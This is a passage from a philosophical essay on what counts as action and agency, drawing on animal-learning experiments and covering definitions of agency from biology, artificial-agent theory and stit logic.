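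Hyman's answer relies on animals having parts with different functions. A spider catches a fly by using its senses and muscles together, so the whole spider catches the fly, not just its legs or poison glands. In a human, the relevant parts are the motor system, which moves the body, and the cognitive systems, which handle perception, memory, language and the like. A movement belongs to the whole person if it results from these systems working together. This account doesn't appeal to intention. It counts the man's stroking of his beard as something he does, because his brain directs his hand to his chin and keeps it there, but not the beating of his heart.

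Bianchi accepts much of Hyman's account but thinks he draws the line between action and non-action in the wrong place. A person who does a sum in her head is acting, yet she doesn't seem to need her motor system, and a completely paralysed person could do the same sum. Experiments have found activity in the motor system during many kinds of thinking, especially thinking about movement. Bianchi replies that this activity may sometimes be only a by-product, and that ideas such as justice don't correspond to any movement. If Hyman dropped the motor system from his account, mental arithmetic would count as action, but so would far too much else. When a person's brain combines the colour and shape of an apple into a single image, that would count as her action, though nobody thinks of it as something she does. A person who becomes upset at an insult would also count as making herself upset.

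The original version has a similar problem. Someone who sees a snake and feels her body prepare to run undergoes a change involving both her cognitive and motor systems, but she doesn't seem to be doing anything yet. Bianchi therefore proposes a narrower test based on the executive system, a group of mental processes that keep information in mind, suppress distractions and switch between tasks. When someone searches a garden for a robin, these processes keep the image of a robin in memory, direct her eyes and help her ignore other birds. The test works well for mental arithmetic, but it is less clear that it works for the beard, since a man who strokes his beard absent-mindedly is using these processes mainly to read the newspaper. If they have no part in moving his hand, Bianchi's test would exclude the sort of movement that made Hyman's account attractive.

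### Three replies on behalf of the standard conception

Someone who wants to keep Davidson's criterion can say that the man does intend to stroke his beard but hasn't noticed. This makes some sense, because people know many things they aren't thinking about, such as their own address, and he might know what his hand is doing in the same way. If so, he could tell his wife at once if she asked. But sometimes his honest answer would be "Was I?", and then he didn't know. For Anscombe, the question "Why?" would then have no application. Davidson also required agents to know what they are doing under some description, so he can't give this reply in such cases either unless he gives up that requirement.

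The man might still offer a reason afterwards, perhaps that it helps him to concentrate. Carruthers would distrust this answer for the same reason he would distrust the braking driver's. And if the only evidence for the hidden intention is that the man could have stopped, then "He intended it" means only "He controlled it", and Frankfurt would have no reason to object to that.

Habits that serve a purpose are easier to explain. Davidson noted that people who tie their shoelaces can't describe how their fingers move, and may not be able to make the same movements without the laces. Still, they know that they are moving their fingers in whatever way it takes to tie the laces, and they do this intentionally. The same is true of an experienced driver changing gear or a walker taking a step. Each movement is part of something larger that the person means to do. Some of Hyman's cases may fit as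 well, since a woman who shifts her weight to keep her balance on a ladder may be intentionally standing on it. But this reply doesn't cover the man who strokes his beard while reading a newspaper, because the stroking isn't part of the reading. It doesn't cover people who talk in their sleep either, because there is nothing larger that they mean to do by talking.

The third reply is to restrict the standard conception to one kind of action. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that the causal theory may describe only intentional agency and the unintentional actions that derive from it. The theory would then be compatible with simpler kinds of agency, including what some researchers call minimal agency. If defenders of the standard conception restrict it in the same way, the spider, the sleeper and the beard would no longer be counterexamples. But the conception would then define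 only one important kind of action rather than action in general, and that is hardly more than Alvarez and Hyman already grant.

### How much of this is about the word "agent"?

The dispute about acid is almost entirely verbal. Taylor, Alvarez and Hyman agree that acid dissolves zinc and does not choose to. They disagree only about whether this is enough to call it an agent. Alvarez and Hyman can rightly point out that chemists talk about agents, and their opponents can rightly answer that a word that applies to acid does not help us understand people. Whether the queen performed one action or two also makes no difference to whether she needed an intention, because the standard conception is compatible with either count.

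Whether the man intends to stroke his beard is a question of fact, provided that "intend" means more than "control". If intentions are states that help to start and guide movements, either such a state is guiding his hand or something simpler is. Psychologists could test this, for example by seeing whether people adjust an idle movement when its effects change, as they would adjust a purposeful one. The dispute between Davidson and Frankfurt is also partly factual, because it depends on whether people and spiders guide their limbs in the same basic way. The dispute between Hyman and Bianchi is too, because it depends on which brain systems produce a given movement.

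Alvarez and Hyman count the dog that lay down when the shepherd told it to as an agent, but they also count the wind that shut the gate. Frankfurt's account separates the two because the dog, unlike the wind, guides its own movement. On Davidson's original criterion, the dog acted only if it intended something, and the meaning of "action" cannot settle whether it had an intention.

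## Do animals act intentionally, and what would show it?

On Davidson's account, the dog that lay down at the shepherd's command acted intentionally only if it had a suitable desire and belief, such as a desire for a biscuit and a belief that lying down would get it one. Davidson thought that dogs have no beliefs, and other philosophers have argued on related grounds that animals can't act for reasons. Psychologists have asked the narrower question of whether an animal's behaviour depends on what outcome it expects and whether it still wants that outcome. They have found ways to test this, mainly with rats.

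### Can a dog believe that the cat is up the tree?

Suppose a dog chases a cat up a tree and stands barking at the bottom. Most people would say the dog believes that the cat is up the tree. *Animal Agency* (Steward, 2022) describes a doubt about this that goes back to the philosopher Stephen Stich. The dog may not distinguish cats from squirrels and other small animals it likes to chase, or trees from bushes. If so, the words "cat" and "tree" reflect our concepts rather than the dog's, and it is unclear what words should replace them.

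Glock (2020), in *Determinacy of content*, reconstructs an argument of this kind from Stich and Davidson:

1. Saying that an animal has beliefs is empty unless something counts as its believing one particular thing rather than another.
2. Because animals have no language, nothing counts as this.
3. So saying that animals have beliefs is empty.

Hans-Johann Glock generally defends animal minds, but he writes that nobody has ever rebutted this objection. The second premise still looks too strong. If the dog stays at the tree when a squirrel runs off across the grass, but leaves when the cat jumps down, it is keeping track of the cat, not just any small animal. Such tests will never show that the dog has exactly our concept of a cat, but a four-year-old can believe that there is a cat up the tree without having a vet's concept of one.

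Davidson also argued that nobody can have beliefs without having the concept of a belief. If he thinks there is a coin in his pocket and finds none, he is surprised, and he took surprise to involve realising that his earlier belief was false. He thought only creatures with language can have the concept of a belief. Glock is not convinced by this argument, although he thinks some of Davidson's other arguments help to show how far thought depends on language. A dog that looks for its ball under the sofa and then tries behind the door has corrected a mistake, apparently without thinking about its own beliefs.

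Steward uses birds to illustrate a further problem with intentions. A bird in its first breeding season chooses moss and grasses and weaves them into a nest, although it has never had eggs or chicks. If it has no idea what the nest is for, it is hard to say that it intends to build one, though it might still intend to pick up a particular piece of moss. Impressive behaviour may therefore be weaker evidence of intention than simple behaviour.

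### Must an animal be able to give its reasons?

Kenny held that only a being that can give reasons can act for them, but in *Will, Freedom and Power* (1975) he accepted that an animal can do one thing in order to do another. A cat may crouch by a hole in order to catch a mouse. But Kenny denied that the cat crouches for the reason that this will help it catch the mouse.

Glock (2019), in *Agency, Intelligence and Reasons in Animals*, defends the opposite view by building it up from simpler abilities. Niederl (2021), in *Practical Animal Reasoning*, sets out the steps. To act, an animal must be able to respond to the same stimulus in different ways, and its information about the world must be separate from its desires. Leopard frogs allegedly snap at any black spot they see, whether or not they are hungry, so for them seeing the spot amounts to going for it. A pig that looks for mud only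 when it wants to wallow has information about the mud that is separate from its desire to wallow.

Glock then argues that reasons are facts, not states of mind. Someone takes an umbrella because it is raining, not because she believes it is raining. An animal can therefore act in the light of a reason simply by being aware of its surroundings. Glock grants that thinking about a reason as a reason requires some language. But he denies that acting in the light of reasons requires such reflection, since nobody could learn to reflect on her reasons if she didn't already have some.

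Keil, in *Beyond Assimilationism and Differentialism*, replies that a fact doesn't move an agent who is unaware of it. Glock allows for this by saying that agents act in the light of facts as they see them. Keil thinks this brings Glock's theory very close to Davidson's, in which the agent's beliefs and desires provide the reason. On either theory, Keil argues, animals can't act for reasons. He regards reasons as answers to the question why someone did something, and animals neither ask nor answer such questions.

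Keil seems right that Glock still needs something like belief. But the appeal to questions and answers has the same weakness as Kenny's argument, because it rests on a confusion between acting for a reason and being able to state that reason. A woman who loses her speech after a stroke can still take her umbrella because it is raining. She could once have stated that reason, but the lost ability doesn't help explain why she takes the umbrella now.

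### Seeing animals as agents

Helen Steward's defence of animal agency doesn't rely on attributing beliefs to animals. Her example in *Animal Agency* (2009) is a cockerel crossing a farmyard. We might explain its crossing by saying that it saw a dog through the gate, wanted shade, or was trying to get nearer to the hens. None of these explanations requires us to say that the cockerel believes something. We also assume that the cockerel settles its own route, even if instinct makes it look for shade.

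*Do Animals Have Free Will?*, in The Philosophers' Magazine, makes the related claim that the idea of action applies primarily to animals and that we borrow it to describe inanimate things. Like Richard Taylor's acid, oxygen and water can't help what they do when they rust iron, so they aren't true agents.

Steward supports her view with experiments on infants. In one, seven-month-olds watched a film in which a large object moved towards another and stopped just short of it, and then the second object moved. They looked at this longer than at a film in which the objects touched, which suggests it surprised them. When people took the place of the objects, the difference disappeared. So the infants seemed to expect objects, but not people, to need a push.

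In another experiment, twelve-month-olds repeatedly saw a small circle jump over an obstacle to reach a larger circle. After the experimenters removed the obstacle, the infants looked longer when the small circle kept jumping than when it took the straight route, as though they expected it to reach its goal efficiently. Most psychologists think children don't begin to attribute beliefs until at least the middle of their second year. Steward infers that children have a concept of an agent before they have a concept of belief, and she argues that adults keep this simpler concept.

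However, the infants applied their concept to a circle on a screen, which had no goal. Steward accepts that adults can make similar mistakes. A paramecium, a single-celled creature that swims by beating tiny hairs, looks purposeful under a microscope, but if a few simple equations govern its movement, nothing is left for an agent to determine. She also says she aims less to show that animals are agents than that we can hardly help seeing them as agents. That tendency, like the way English speakers write about tigers, is mainly evidence about people.

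The argument has another gap, because children could recognise agents before they understand belief even if every agent has beliefs. Similarly, a child learns what water is long before she learns about hydrogen, though there is no water without hydrogen. The infant studies count against Davidson's view that one can't grasp the idea of an agent without the idea of belief, but they don't show whether cockerels have beliefs.

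### Two tests for an intentional action

The psychologists Cecilia Heyes and Anthony Dickinson (1990), in *The Intentionality of Animal Action*, proposed criteria that experimenters can apply to animals. They started from the familiar idea that a desire and a belief together cause an intentional action. This gives two criteria:

- *The belief criterion*: the behaviour depends on its actual relation to the outcome, so it should change if it stops bringing the outcome about.
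- *The desire criterion*: the behaviour depends on the value of the outcome, so it should change if the animal stops wanting it.

Watching an animal is seldom enough to tell whether it meets the criteria for intentional action. A chick that runs to a bowl of food seems to want the food and to believe that running will get it there. Hershberger (1986), in *An approach through the looking-glass*, tested this by making a food bowl move in the same direction as the chick, but twice as fast. The bowl got further away when the chick ran towards it and caught up when the chick ran away. The chicks kept chasing the food and didn't learn to run the other way. Their running depended on where the food was, not on what running achieved, so it fails the belief criterion.

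Rats pressing levers do better. One way to test them is to change the *contingency* between pressing and reward, which is the difference that pressing makes to the chance of getting the reward:

ΔP = P(reward | press) − P(reward | no press)

Suppose a press brings a drop of water with probability 0.05, and the rat gets no water in any second without a press. Then ΔP is 0.05. If the experimenter also gives free water with probability 0.05 in every second without a press, ΔP falls to zero. Water follows a press as often as before, but pressing no longer makes water more likely. *The effect of contingency upon the appetitive conditioning of free-operant behavior* (Hammond, 1980) reports that thirsty rats pressed much less when ΔP fell to zero.

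Free water might also reduce pressing just because the rats spend more time drinking. Dickinson and Mulatero checked for this in 1989 by giving free food of either the same kind that the lever provided or a different kind, since both take time to eat. Pressing fell more when the free food was the same kind.

*Outcome devaluation* tests the desire criterion. Christopher Adams and Dickinson published the best-known version in 1981, in *Instrumental responding following reinforcer devaluation*. It has three stages:

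1. Hungry rats learn to press a lever for one kind of food pellet. They also get another kind that doesn't depend on pressing.
2. With the lever out of reach, each rat eats one of the two foods and then has an injection that makes it ill. It learns to refuse that food.
3. The lever comes back, but pressing it no longer produces anything.

Rats pressed less if they had turned against the food they used to earn by pressing than if they had turned against the free food. Both groups had been ill, so illness alone doesn't explain the difference.

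The final stage has to take place without food, because if pellets still came, a rat might learn that pressing now has a nasty result. In this experiment, no rat ever experienced a press followed by a food it disliked, so each rat had to combine two things it had learned separately, that pressing produces this food and that this food is bad.

This result also helps answer Stich's doubt. The rat is guided by information about one kind of pellet, not just about food in general. It may represent that pellet by its taste, smell or texture, and further experiments could narrow this down. Such a representation may not be a belief in Davidson's sense, but it can play the role he gave beliefs in explaining actions.

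Dickinson has himself warned against overestimating how much rats reason, and Shepherd (2021) discusses one of his examples in *The Shape of Agency*. Rats drink a sweetened mixture of orange and lime, and then an unsweetened lime drink. Afterwards they prefer plain orange to plain lime. They seem to have reasoned that the sweetness came from either the orange or the lime, and that it wasn't the lime. Dickinson's explanation is that the lime reminds the rats of both orange and sweetness, which strengthens the association between those two. A similar process might connect the lever, the pellet and the memory of illness. The rat would then still press, or not press, because of what it expects to get, but the result would be no evidence that it reasons.

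### How the same lever press becomes a habit

Adams (1982), in *Variations in the sensitivity of instrumental responding to reinforcer devaluation*, changed the amount of training. Some rats received sugar pellets for 100 presses and others for 500. Half of each group then became ill after eating the pellets, while the other half had the pellets and the illness at separate times. This made four groups:

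| Rewarded presses | Illness | Pressing in the final test |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | after the pellets | lower than in the comparison group |
| 100 | at a separate time | comparison group |
| 500 | after the pellets | about the same as in the comparison group |
| 500 | at a separate time | comparison group |

After 500 rewarded presses, the rats kept pressing the lever for pellets they would no longer eat. The usual explanation is that two processes can produce the same movement. At first, a rat presses because it expects a pellet and wants one. Each reward also strengthens a direct link between the sight of the lever and the press, until the sight alone is enough and pressing has become a habit. People do something similar when they drive to their old house a week after moving.

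By Heyes and Dickinson's criteria, a rat's lever press is intentional after light training but not after heavy training, although the two might look exactly alike on film. Judging whether animals act intentionally by how purposeful they look is therefore risky, and the answer for rats can differ from one press to another. But anyone who thinks that agents need only be *capable* of intentional action can count both the lightly and the heavily trained rat as agents, since the heavily trained rat can still learn new actions.

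Having to choose between actions seems to help keep rats sensitive to the value of an outcome, so the number of presses isn't the only factor. Kosaki and Dickinson (2010), in *Choice and contingency in the development of habits during instrumental conditioning*, gave some rats two actions, each of which produced a different food. Even after long training, these rats did less of the action whose food had lost its value, while rats with only one action became insensitive to the change.

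### Triggering, coaxing and persuading a dog

These experiments suggest how to distinguish three ways a shepherd might get her dog into the car. She may *trigger* a trained response with a word, so that the dog jumps in whether or not it still wants what it used to get by jumping in. She may *coax* it with a biscuit, so that it jumps in because it wants the biscuit and expects to get it that way. Or she may *persuade* it by giving it a reason that it recognises as a reason.

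Persuading an animal requires more than coaxing it, which requires only what the lightly trained rats have. In *Animal rationality through higher-order reasons*, Niederl and Virányi (2026) say that to respond to a reason as a reason is to recognise that a fact favours doing something and to act, or try to act, because of this. A dog might jump in for the biscuit without thinking of the biscuit as a point in favour of jumping. Steward similarly says that one can train a dog but arguably can't get it to see that there are better ways of doing things.

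Recent research on dogs and words mostly concerns what dogs recognise. In *Event-related potentials reveal limited readiness to access phonetic details during word processing in dogs*, Magyari and colleagues (2020) recorded the brain activity of 17 dogs as they listened to familiar instructions and nonsense words. The dogs' brains responded differently to instructions and to nonsense words that sounded very different from them, but the researchers found no difference when the nonsense word sounded similar to the instruction, as "sut" does to "sit". So dogs recognise instructions, though perhaps only roughly. This is compatible with triggering, since a rough match is enough to set off a trained response.

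In a study by Boros and colleagues (2024), *Neural evidence for referential understanding of object words in dogs*, the owners of 18 dogs named toys their dogs knew, and after each name showed the dog either that toy or a different one. The dogs' brain activity differed between the two cases, which suggests that the word had led them to expect a particular object. If so, a word can do more than trigger a movement in a dog. But expecting a ball on hearing "ball" is different from fetching it in order to get something.

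In *How do soundboard-trained dogs respond to human button presses?* (2024), Bastos and colleagues studied 59 dogs whose owners had taught them to use buttons that play recorded words. Researchers tested 30 at home, and owners tested the other 29. The dogs behaved appropriately when they heard words for playing or going outside, whether a person spoke the word or pressed the button, and whether that person was the owner or a stranger. So the dogs weren't relying on their owner's body language. But a dog that goes to the door on hearing "outside" may be expecting a walk, or it may have learned to go to the door when it hears that sound.

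A devaluation test would separate these explanations. Suppose a dog learns to sit for cheese and to give a paw for sausage. Its owner then lets it eat as much cheese as it wants, hides all the food, and gives both commands. If the dog gives its paw as readily as ever but is reluctant to sit, it has been sitting for the cheese. If it still does both equally readily, although it would now refuse the cheese, the command to sit is triggering a habit. The test would also help with the dog that sits only when its owner is holding a biscuit, because hiding the food rules out the possibility that the sight of it triggers sitting.

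None of the three word studies included such a test. They show that people can give dogs recognisable signals, and they give some evidence that dogs expect particular things when they hear those signals. Coaxing is the most natural explanation of much of what dogs do for food, and it would be surprising if dogs couldn't do what rats can. Still, an inference from rats to dogs is weaker than a direct test, and obeying a well-drilled command is the kind of behaviour that could have become a habit.

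The evidence for persuasion is weaker. Niederl and Virányi examine an experiment by Takaoka and colleagues in which a person pointed to one of two containers. At first she always pointed to the one with food, then she sometimes pointed to the empty one, and finally she was reliable again. In the final stage, the dogs tended to stop following her pointing, but they followed a new person's. The philosophers Giacomo Melis and Susana Monsó had suggested that the dogs might have thought the first person was unreliable. If so, they would have been judging the quality of their evidence as well as where the food was.

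Niederl and Virányi give a simpler explanation. The dogs had followed this person's pointing to an empty container several times, so they associated it less strongly with food. They had no such experience with the new person. This kind of explanation is hard to rule out when animals learn that a source is unreliable by being disappointed, because the disappointments alone may explain what they do next.

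One proposed experiment tests whether an animal can make a useful choice in a situation where it has never been rewarded for that choice. The animal can reach food through a clear tunnel or an opaque one. In separate training sessions, it learns that the tunnels lead to food, that one of them is opaque, and that a particular person competes with it for food. Then, for the first time, it has to choose a tunnel while the competitor watches. The opaque tunnel normally has no advantage, but it does when a competitor is there. If the animal chose the opaque tunnel straight away, earlier rewards for doing so in front of a competitor could not explain the choice. Such a result in dogs would be a reason to say that they can do more than respond to coaxing.

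### The case of Megan the chimpanzee

Arruda and Povinelli (2015), in *Chimps as secret agents*, argue that chimpanzees are intentional agents even if they can't think about their own reasons. They call an action *reason-considered* if the agent takes an explicit attitude toward the reasons for it, as a cook might when choosing between two tools. An action is *reason-directed* if something like a belief and a desire guides it without such reflection. Purely accidental or reflexive behaviour is neither. They think most everyday human action, including stirring soup and walking a well-behaved dog, is reason-directed.

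To act in this way, a chimpanzee must be able to prefer some things to others, keep track of relevant facts, and direct its body towards what it prefers. Arruda and Povinelli illustrate this with Megan, a chimpanzee who had learned to put a 7-kilogram box on a platform for a slice of banana. After four lifts, the experimenters replaced the box with one that looked the same but weighed 1.5 kilograms. Megan lifted it much too high, recovered, and put it in the right place. Over the next few lifts she adjusted to the new weight. Results for a group of seven chimpanzees show the same pattern.

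Arruda and Povinelli take the mistake to show that Megan had an aim and that the lift didn't go as she expected. But people make the same mistake when they pick up an empty milk carton they think is full, and their muscles may simply be using the force that worked last time. Megan's recovery is better evidence of an aim, since she still got the box to the platform. But she had been trained to lift the box for banana, so the lift could have been partly habit. To find out, one would have to test whether she still lifted the box when she no longer wanted banana.

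Arruda and Povinelli's main human example has a similar difficulty. Someone drives home without paying attention and can't remember how she did it. They call her driving reason-directed because she avoids pedestrians and stops at red lights. But if she ends up at the house she moved out of last week, her choice of route fails the desire criterion. Reason-directed action therefore seems to include both actions that depend on their outcomes and habits that no longer do.

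Chimpanzees' mistakes with tools are more revealing. Chimpanzees with years of practice had to pull in a banana with one of two hooked sticks. One had a rigid hook, and the other a springy hook that gave way. When both sticks lay in position beside bananas, the chimpanzees quickly gave up on the springy one. But when they had to choose a stick and carry it over, they were content to take the springy one, even when the hook bent in their hands.

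The philosopher Susan Hurley thought that acting for reasons requires some ability to use the same means for different ends and to apply knowledge from one situation to another. Arruda and Povinelli object that, on this view, the chimpanzees with the springy sticks would not be acting as agents, although they are clearly trying to get a banana. Their objection is convincing about intention, since a person who tries to open a tin with a spoon is also acting intentionally. The chimpanzees' failures do suggest that they weren't thinking about what made a stick suitable, which one would expect of them if they were deliberating.

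Hurley's view is also more generous to animals than this objection suggests. *Making sense of animals* describes them as occupying "islands of practical rationality", meaning that they can have reasons for acting in one setting that they can't apply elsewhere. Shepherd recounts Hurley's example of chimpanzees that failed to work out that a helpful companion was misinformed about where food was. But when competing for food, low-ranking chimpanzees readily noticed what a dominant one had and hadn't seen.

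### Intermediate in intention or in deliberation?

Shepherd ranks agents by level. Systems like the paramecium are near the bottom. They represent no goals, but their needs set a standard for their behaviour. Animals that can perceive things and set goals for themselves rank higher. Some of these, such as the rats with the orange and lime drinks, use simpler means than reasoning to get similar results. Animals with what he calls higher animal agency make real practical inferences. Such an animal might have the rule "If it's ripe, eat it", see a ripe fruit, and form the goal of eating that fruit because of how these thoughts are related. It doesn't have to think about its own thoughts. Humans can also reflect on their reasons and make long-term plans.

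Shepherd's ladder shows how the abilities build on each other, but it doesn't say exactly where each species belongs. The experiments allow some judgements:

- **Paramecia** give no sign of intention, and a few facts about the water may be enough to predict how they move.
- **Digger wasps** look more purposeful than they may be. A wasp leaves a paralysed cricket at the entrance to her burrow, goes in to inspect it, and then drags the cricket inside. If someone moves the cricket a few inches during the inspection, she brings it back and inspects the burrow again, reportedly as often as this happens. Shepherd notes that the real behaviour may be more complicated.
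- **Chicks** fail the belief criterion when they run towards food. This doesn't show that they would fail it in everything they do.
- **Rats** meet both criteria when they press a lever after light training. They are the clearest case of intentional action in an animal without language.
- **Dogs** probably act intentionally when people coax them, but their responses to familiar commands may be habits.
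- **Chimpanzees** very probably act intentionally, given how they recover from errors and switch between tools.

A rat that presses a lever because it wants a pellet and expects to get one fully intends to press it, so in that sense rats are not an intermediate case of intention. But species differ in the range of things they can intend and in how well they can adapt their intentions to new situations. A rat can try to get sugar, for example, but can't try to save some for a visitor next week. In this respect animals lie between people and paramecia, and a species may be close to people in some settings and far from them in others.

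Deliberation itself may come in simpler forms. Johnson and Redish (2007), in *Neural ensembles in CA3 transiently encode paths forward of the animal at a decision point*, recorded brain cells that normally track where a rat is in a maze. When a rat paused at a junction, these cells briefly represented places ahead of it, first along one path and then the other. This looks like considering two options before choosing, but it doesn't show that the rat compared the reasons for each, or even that looking ahead determined its choice.

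Chimpanzees may do more, but the evidence is again ambiguous. In a study that Niederl and Virányi discuss, chimpanzees saw a large and a small grape go into boxes with lenses that made the large one look small and the small one look large. After some wrong choices, they learned to pick the grape that looked smaller. Melis and Monsó think the chimpanzees may have realised that the grapes only seemed to be those sizes. Niederl and Virányi reply that the chimpanzees could instead have learned a rule about which grape to avoid when it was in a box.

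Rats and chimpanzees are therefore plausible intermediate cases of deliberation, if looking ahead at options counts as part of it. The evidence from commands and pointing gives much less reason to include dogs. Keil warns against making too much of such judgements, since nobody has explained how a very large difference of degree differs from a difference in kind. He adds that there can be clear cases even if there are borderline ones.

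An animal's shortcomings in deliberation may also matter less than they seem to. Shepherd imagines Al, a being who knows everything, can do anything, and is perfectly rational. Al never has to deliberate because he always sees at once what to do, yet he is surely an agent. People deliberate because they are uncertain and their aims conflict. If Al can act without deliberating, a rat's failure to deliberate can't by itself show that it doesn't act, even though the rat, unlike Al, makes many mistakes that deliberation might have prevented.

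## Can agency be defined without intention?

Steward and Hyman left intention out of their accounts of agency, but they started from people and familiar animals. Other researchers have started from bacteria, computer programs or logic, and each of their definitions replaces intention with something else. In *Agency in the Natural World*, Pollon (2019) says that such a definition should neither assume that agents represent the world nor rule it out, because nobody knows which of the simplest organisms do. It should treat actions as movements towards some goal and distinguish them from other things that happen in a body, such as twitches and digestion. It should also connect simple agents with human ones.

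Four cases help to compare the definitions:

- An ordinary thermostat switches the heating on when the room falls below 20 degrees.
- A bacterium swims towards sugar.
- A trained dog lies down on command, purely out of habit.
- A sleepwalker crosses the landing and steps round a chair.

None of them clearly intends what it is doing. Dogs and people can do other things on purpose, so for them the question is whether they are acting on this occasion.

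### Staying alive as a source of norms

The most detailed definition comes from Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde, in *Defining Agency* (2009). They require three things of an agent:

- *Individuality*: the system itself, not an observer, marks the boundary between it and its surroundings.
- *Interactional asymmetry*: the system is an active source of what goes on between it and its surroundings.
- *Normativity*: the system regulates this activity by norms of its own, which it can meet or fail to meet.

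A living cell makes and repairs its own membrane and the chemistry inside it, so its parts form a unit whether or not anyone groups them. A desk, a lamp and a pen, by contrast, make up a "workplace" only because someone finds it useful to group them.

Asymmetry is harder to define. Barandiaran and colleagues look for *modulation*, in which a system changes the conditions under which it interacts with its surroundings. The source of energy doesn't always identify the agent, because a gliding bird gets most of its energy from the wind. Statistics about what influences what don't always identify it either, because someone who dives off a cliff and someone who falls off it move in almost the same way once they are in the air. The diver, however, modulates the interaction by using her muscles to leave solid ground, after which gravity moves her. In their notation, modulation is Δp = H(S) over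 some stretch of time, which means that the state S of the agent changes a condition p of the interaction.

The norms come from what the system needs to keep existing. A bacterium can fail to find food and die, whereas a planet can't fail to follow the laws of nature. A tremor caused by Parkinson's disease starts in the person's own body, but Barandiaran and colleagues don't count it as an action because it isn't governed by any of the person's norms. When a mother cat pulls her kitten close to warm it, the warmth meets one of the kitten's norms, but the mother is the one acting.

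Their formal definition combines these ideas. A system S is an agent, with respect to its coupling C to an environment E, if and only if:

1. S is a network of processes in which each process depends on at least one other, supports at least one other, and would tend to die out alone. S also depends on conditions that depend in turn on E.
2. S modulates C, and the change helps to maintain some of the processes that make up S.

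"With respect to its coupling" means that something can be an agent in one exchange and not in another. The kitten is acting when it crawls towards its mother, but not when she warms it.

The second clause looks too weak. A tremor exercises the muscles, which may help to maintain them, so the clause seems to include a case that the normativity condition excludes. The definition needs to add that the system makes the change *because* it helps, in some sense of "because" that doesn't require intention. A bacterium's chemistry offers such a sense, since its swimming changes with signals from its surroundings and its metabolism, whereas the tremor continues whether or not it does any good.

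Natural selection explains how bacteria came to be able to swim towards sugar, but one can still ask what this ability consists in. That is a reply to the biologist who might object that selection already explains the behaviour and leaves nothing for norms to explain.

Although living cells are their main example, Barandiaran and colleagues don't require an agent to be alive. Habits can also form a network that maintains itself, and a person or animal may act to keep its habits going. Their definition excludes systems whose only norms come from outside, such as a machine that maximises a quantity its designer chose. In *Emergence and Autonomous Agency*, Barandiaran (2025) has since traced agency from protocells, the simplest cell-like systems, to human autonomy.

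### Interactivity, autonomy and adaptability

Floridi and Sanders (2004), in *On the Morality of Artificial Agents*, wanted a definition that would cover software, animals and organisations without first settling whether they have minds. They describe a system by its states and by the rules that take it from one state to the next. An agent must have:

- *interactivity*: it responds to a stimulus by changing its state;
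- *autonomy*: it can change its state without a stimulus;
- *adaptability*: it can change the rules by which its state changes.

An alarm clock that ticks on with nobody touching it is autonomous in the sense used here. It doesn't have to make or repair itself, as it would under Barandiaran and colleagues' definition. Adaptability is more demanding, because the system has to come to respond differently to the same input.

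Whether a system meets the three criteria depends on the *level of abstraction*, which is the set of features that someone chooses to observe. For example, a thermostat might learn when its owners are at home and stop heating the house at noon. Its rules appear to the owners to have changed, so at their level of abstraction it is adaptable. It is not adaptable for the engineer who wrote its program, who sees fixed rules updating a stored timetable.

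This definition does not require goals. A program that changed its state at random, responded to every key press and occasionally rewrote its own rules would satisfy all three criteria, even if nothing it did served a goal. That is a serious gap if Pollon is right that actions are movements towards goals. *Exploring Agentic Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Wissuchek and Zschech, 2025) fills the gap by adding normativity as a fourth condition. But it defines normativity as guidance by goals, including goals that people have set, so its version includes systems that Barandiaran and colleagues meant to exclude.

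### Whole organisms and directedness

The American philosopher Tyler Burge introduced the concept of primitive agency in *Primitive agency and natural norms* (2009). He defines it as functioning, coordinated behaviour by a whole organism that comes from the organism's central capacities for behaviour, not just from one of its subsystems. This definition requires the behaviour to belong to the whole organism, but does not require intention. A paramecium swimming by beating its hairs in a coordinated way therefore exercises primitive agency, while a person's digestion does not qualify because it is the work of her stomach and gut.

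It is hard to say what makes a capacity "central". Pollon considers the cell nucleus and the central nervous system as candidates, but a paramecium has no nervous system and a bacterium has neither. If "central" doesn't refer to any part of the body, it may mean only that the behaviour belongs to the whole organism, which is what the word was supposed to explain. Pollon concludes that no observation could refute Burge's account and that it is therefore trivial.

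This conclusion is too strong, since definitions, unlike predictions, don't have to be refutable. No experiment could refute the definition of a bachelor. But a definition does have to sort cases, and "central" helps little with the difficult ones. When a person snatches her hand from a hot stove, her spinal cord starts the movement before her brain registers the pain. The movement is coordinated and useful and involves her whole arm, and someone could argue either way about whether it is central.

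Pollon's own proposal is easier to apply. Simple organisms often have to balance several needs, such as finding light while avoiding too much of it, and Pollon argues that they move towards the place that is best for them overall. He treats this behaviour as the most basic kind of agency. An experiment could test whether an organism trades one need off against another or responds to each signal separately.

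Fermín Fulda also gives single-celled organisms an intermediate place, arguing that bacteria are too adaptable to be mere automata but lack the open-ended responsiveness to reasons that cognition involves. For him, agency is the capacity to respond to *affordances*, the opportunities and dangers that a creature's surroundings present to it. Sugar is an opportunity for a bacterium whether or not the bacterium represents it as one.

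In *Toward a general model of agency*, Martinelli (2023) defines agency as "autonomous directedness", a definition meant to cover animals, plants, mobs, institutions and machines. Directedness here is a weakened form of aboutness that requires neither a mind nor a purpose. Agents can be active, reactive or, like human beings, proactive.

If aboutness does not require a mind, the definition is broad, but we lose the usual way of telling what something is directed at. A dog's fear is about a wolf because of how the dog takes things to be. A plant that bends towards a window may be directed at the light, the warmth or the brighter side. One could find out by separating these and seeing which the plant follows, as experimenters do with rats and pellets. Without some such test, one could say that a stone rolling downhill is directed at the valley.

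### The logic of seeing to it that something happens

Logicians define agency differently. They ask what follows if a sentence such as "Mary sees to it that the gate is shut" is true, rather than what agents are made of or what they need. They call this construction *stit*, short for "sees to it that". *Backwards and Forwards in the Modal Logic of Agency* (Belnap 1991) traces the idea to Anselm of Canterbury, who proposed around 1100 that to do anything is to make something so or not so.

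Belnap's argument for stit is partly grammatical. Davidson treated actions as events, and set out to show how the parts of a simple sentence such as "Jones buttered the toast" contribute to its meaning. But action sentences also occur inside larger ones, such as "Mary demanded that Jones butter the toast" and "Jones refrained from buttering the toast". Belnap points out that sentences have negations while events do not, so it is hard to say what event a refraining is. Stit can express Jones's refraining as "Jones sees to it that he doesn't see to it that the toast is buttered".

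In 1969 Brian Chellas gave the first explicit account of when such sentences are true. He held that an agent sees to something if it is true in every possible world under the agent's control. Belnap observes that Chellas didn't explain what it means for a world to be under someone's control. Lennart Åqvist made the idea clearer in the 1970s with a branching tree, like the trees game theorists draw to show the possible moves in a game.

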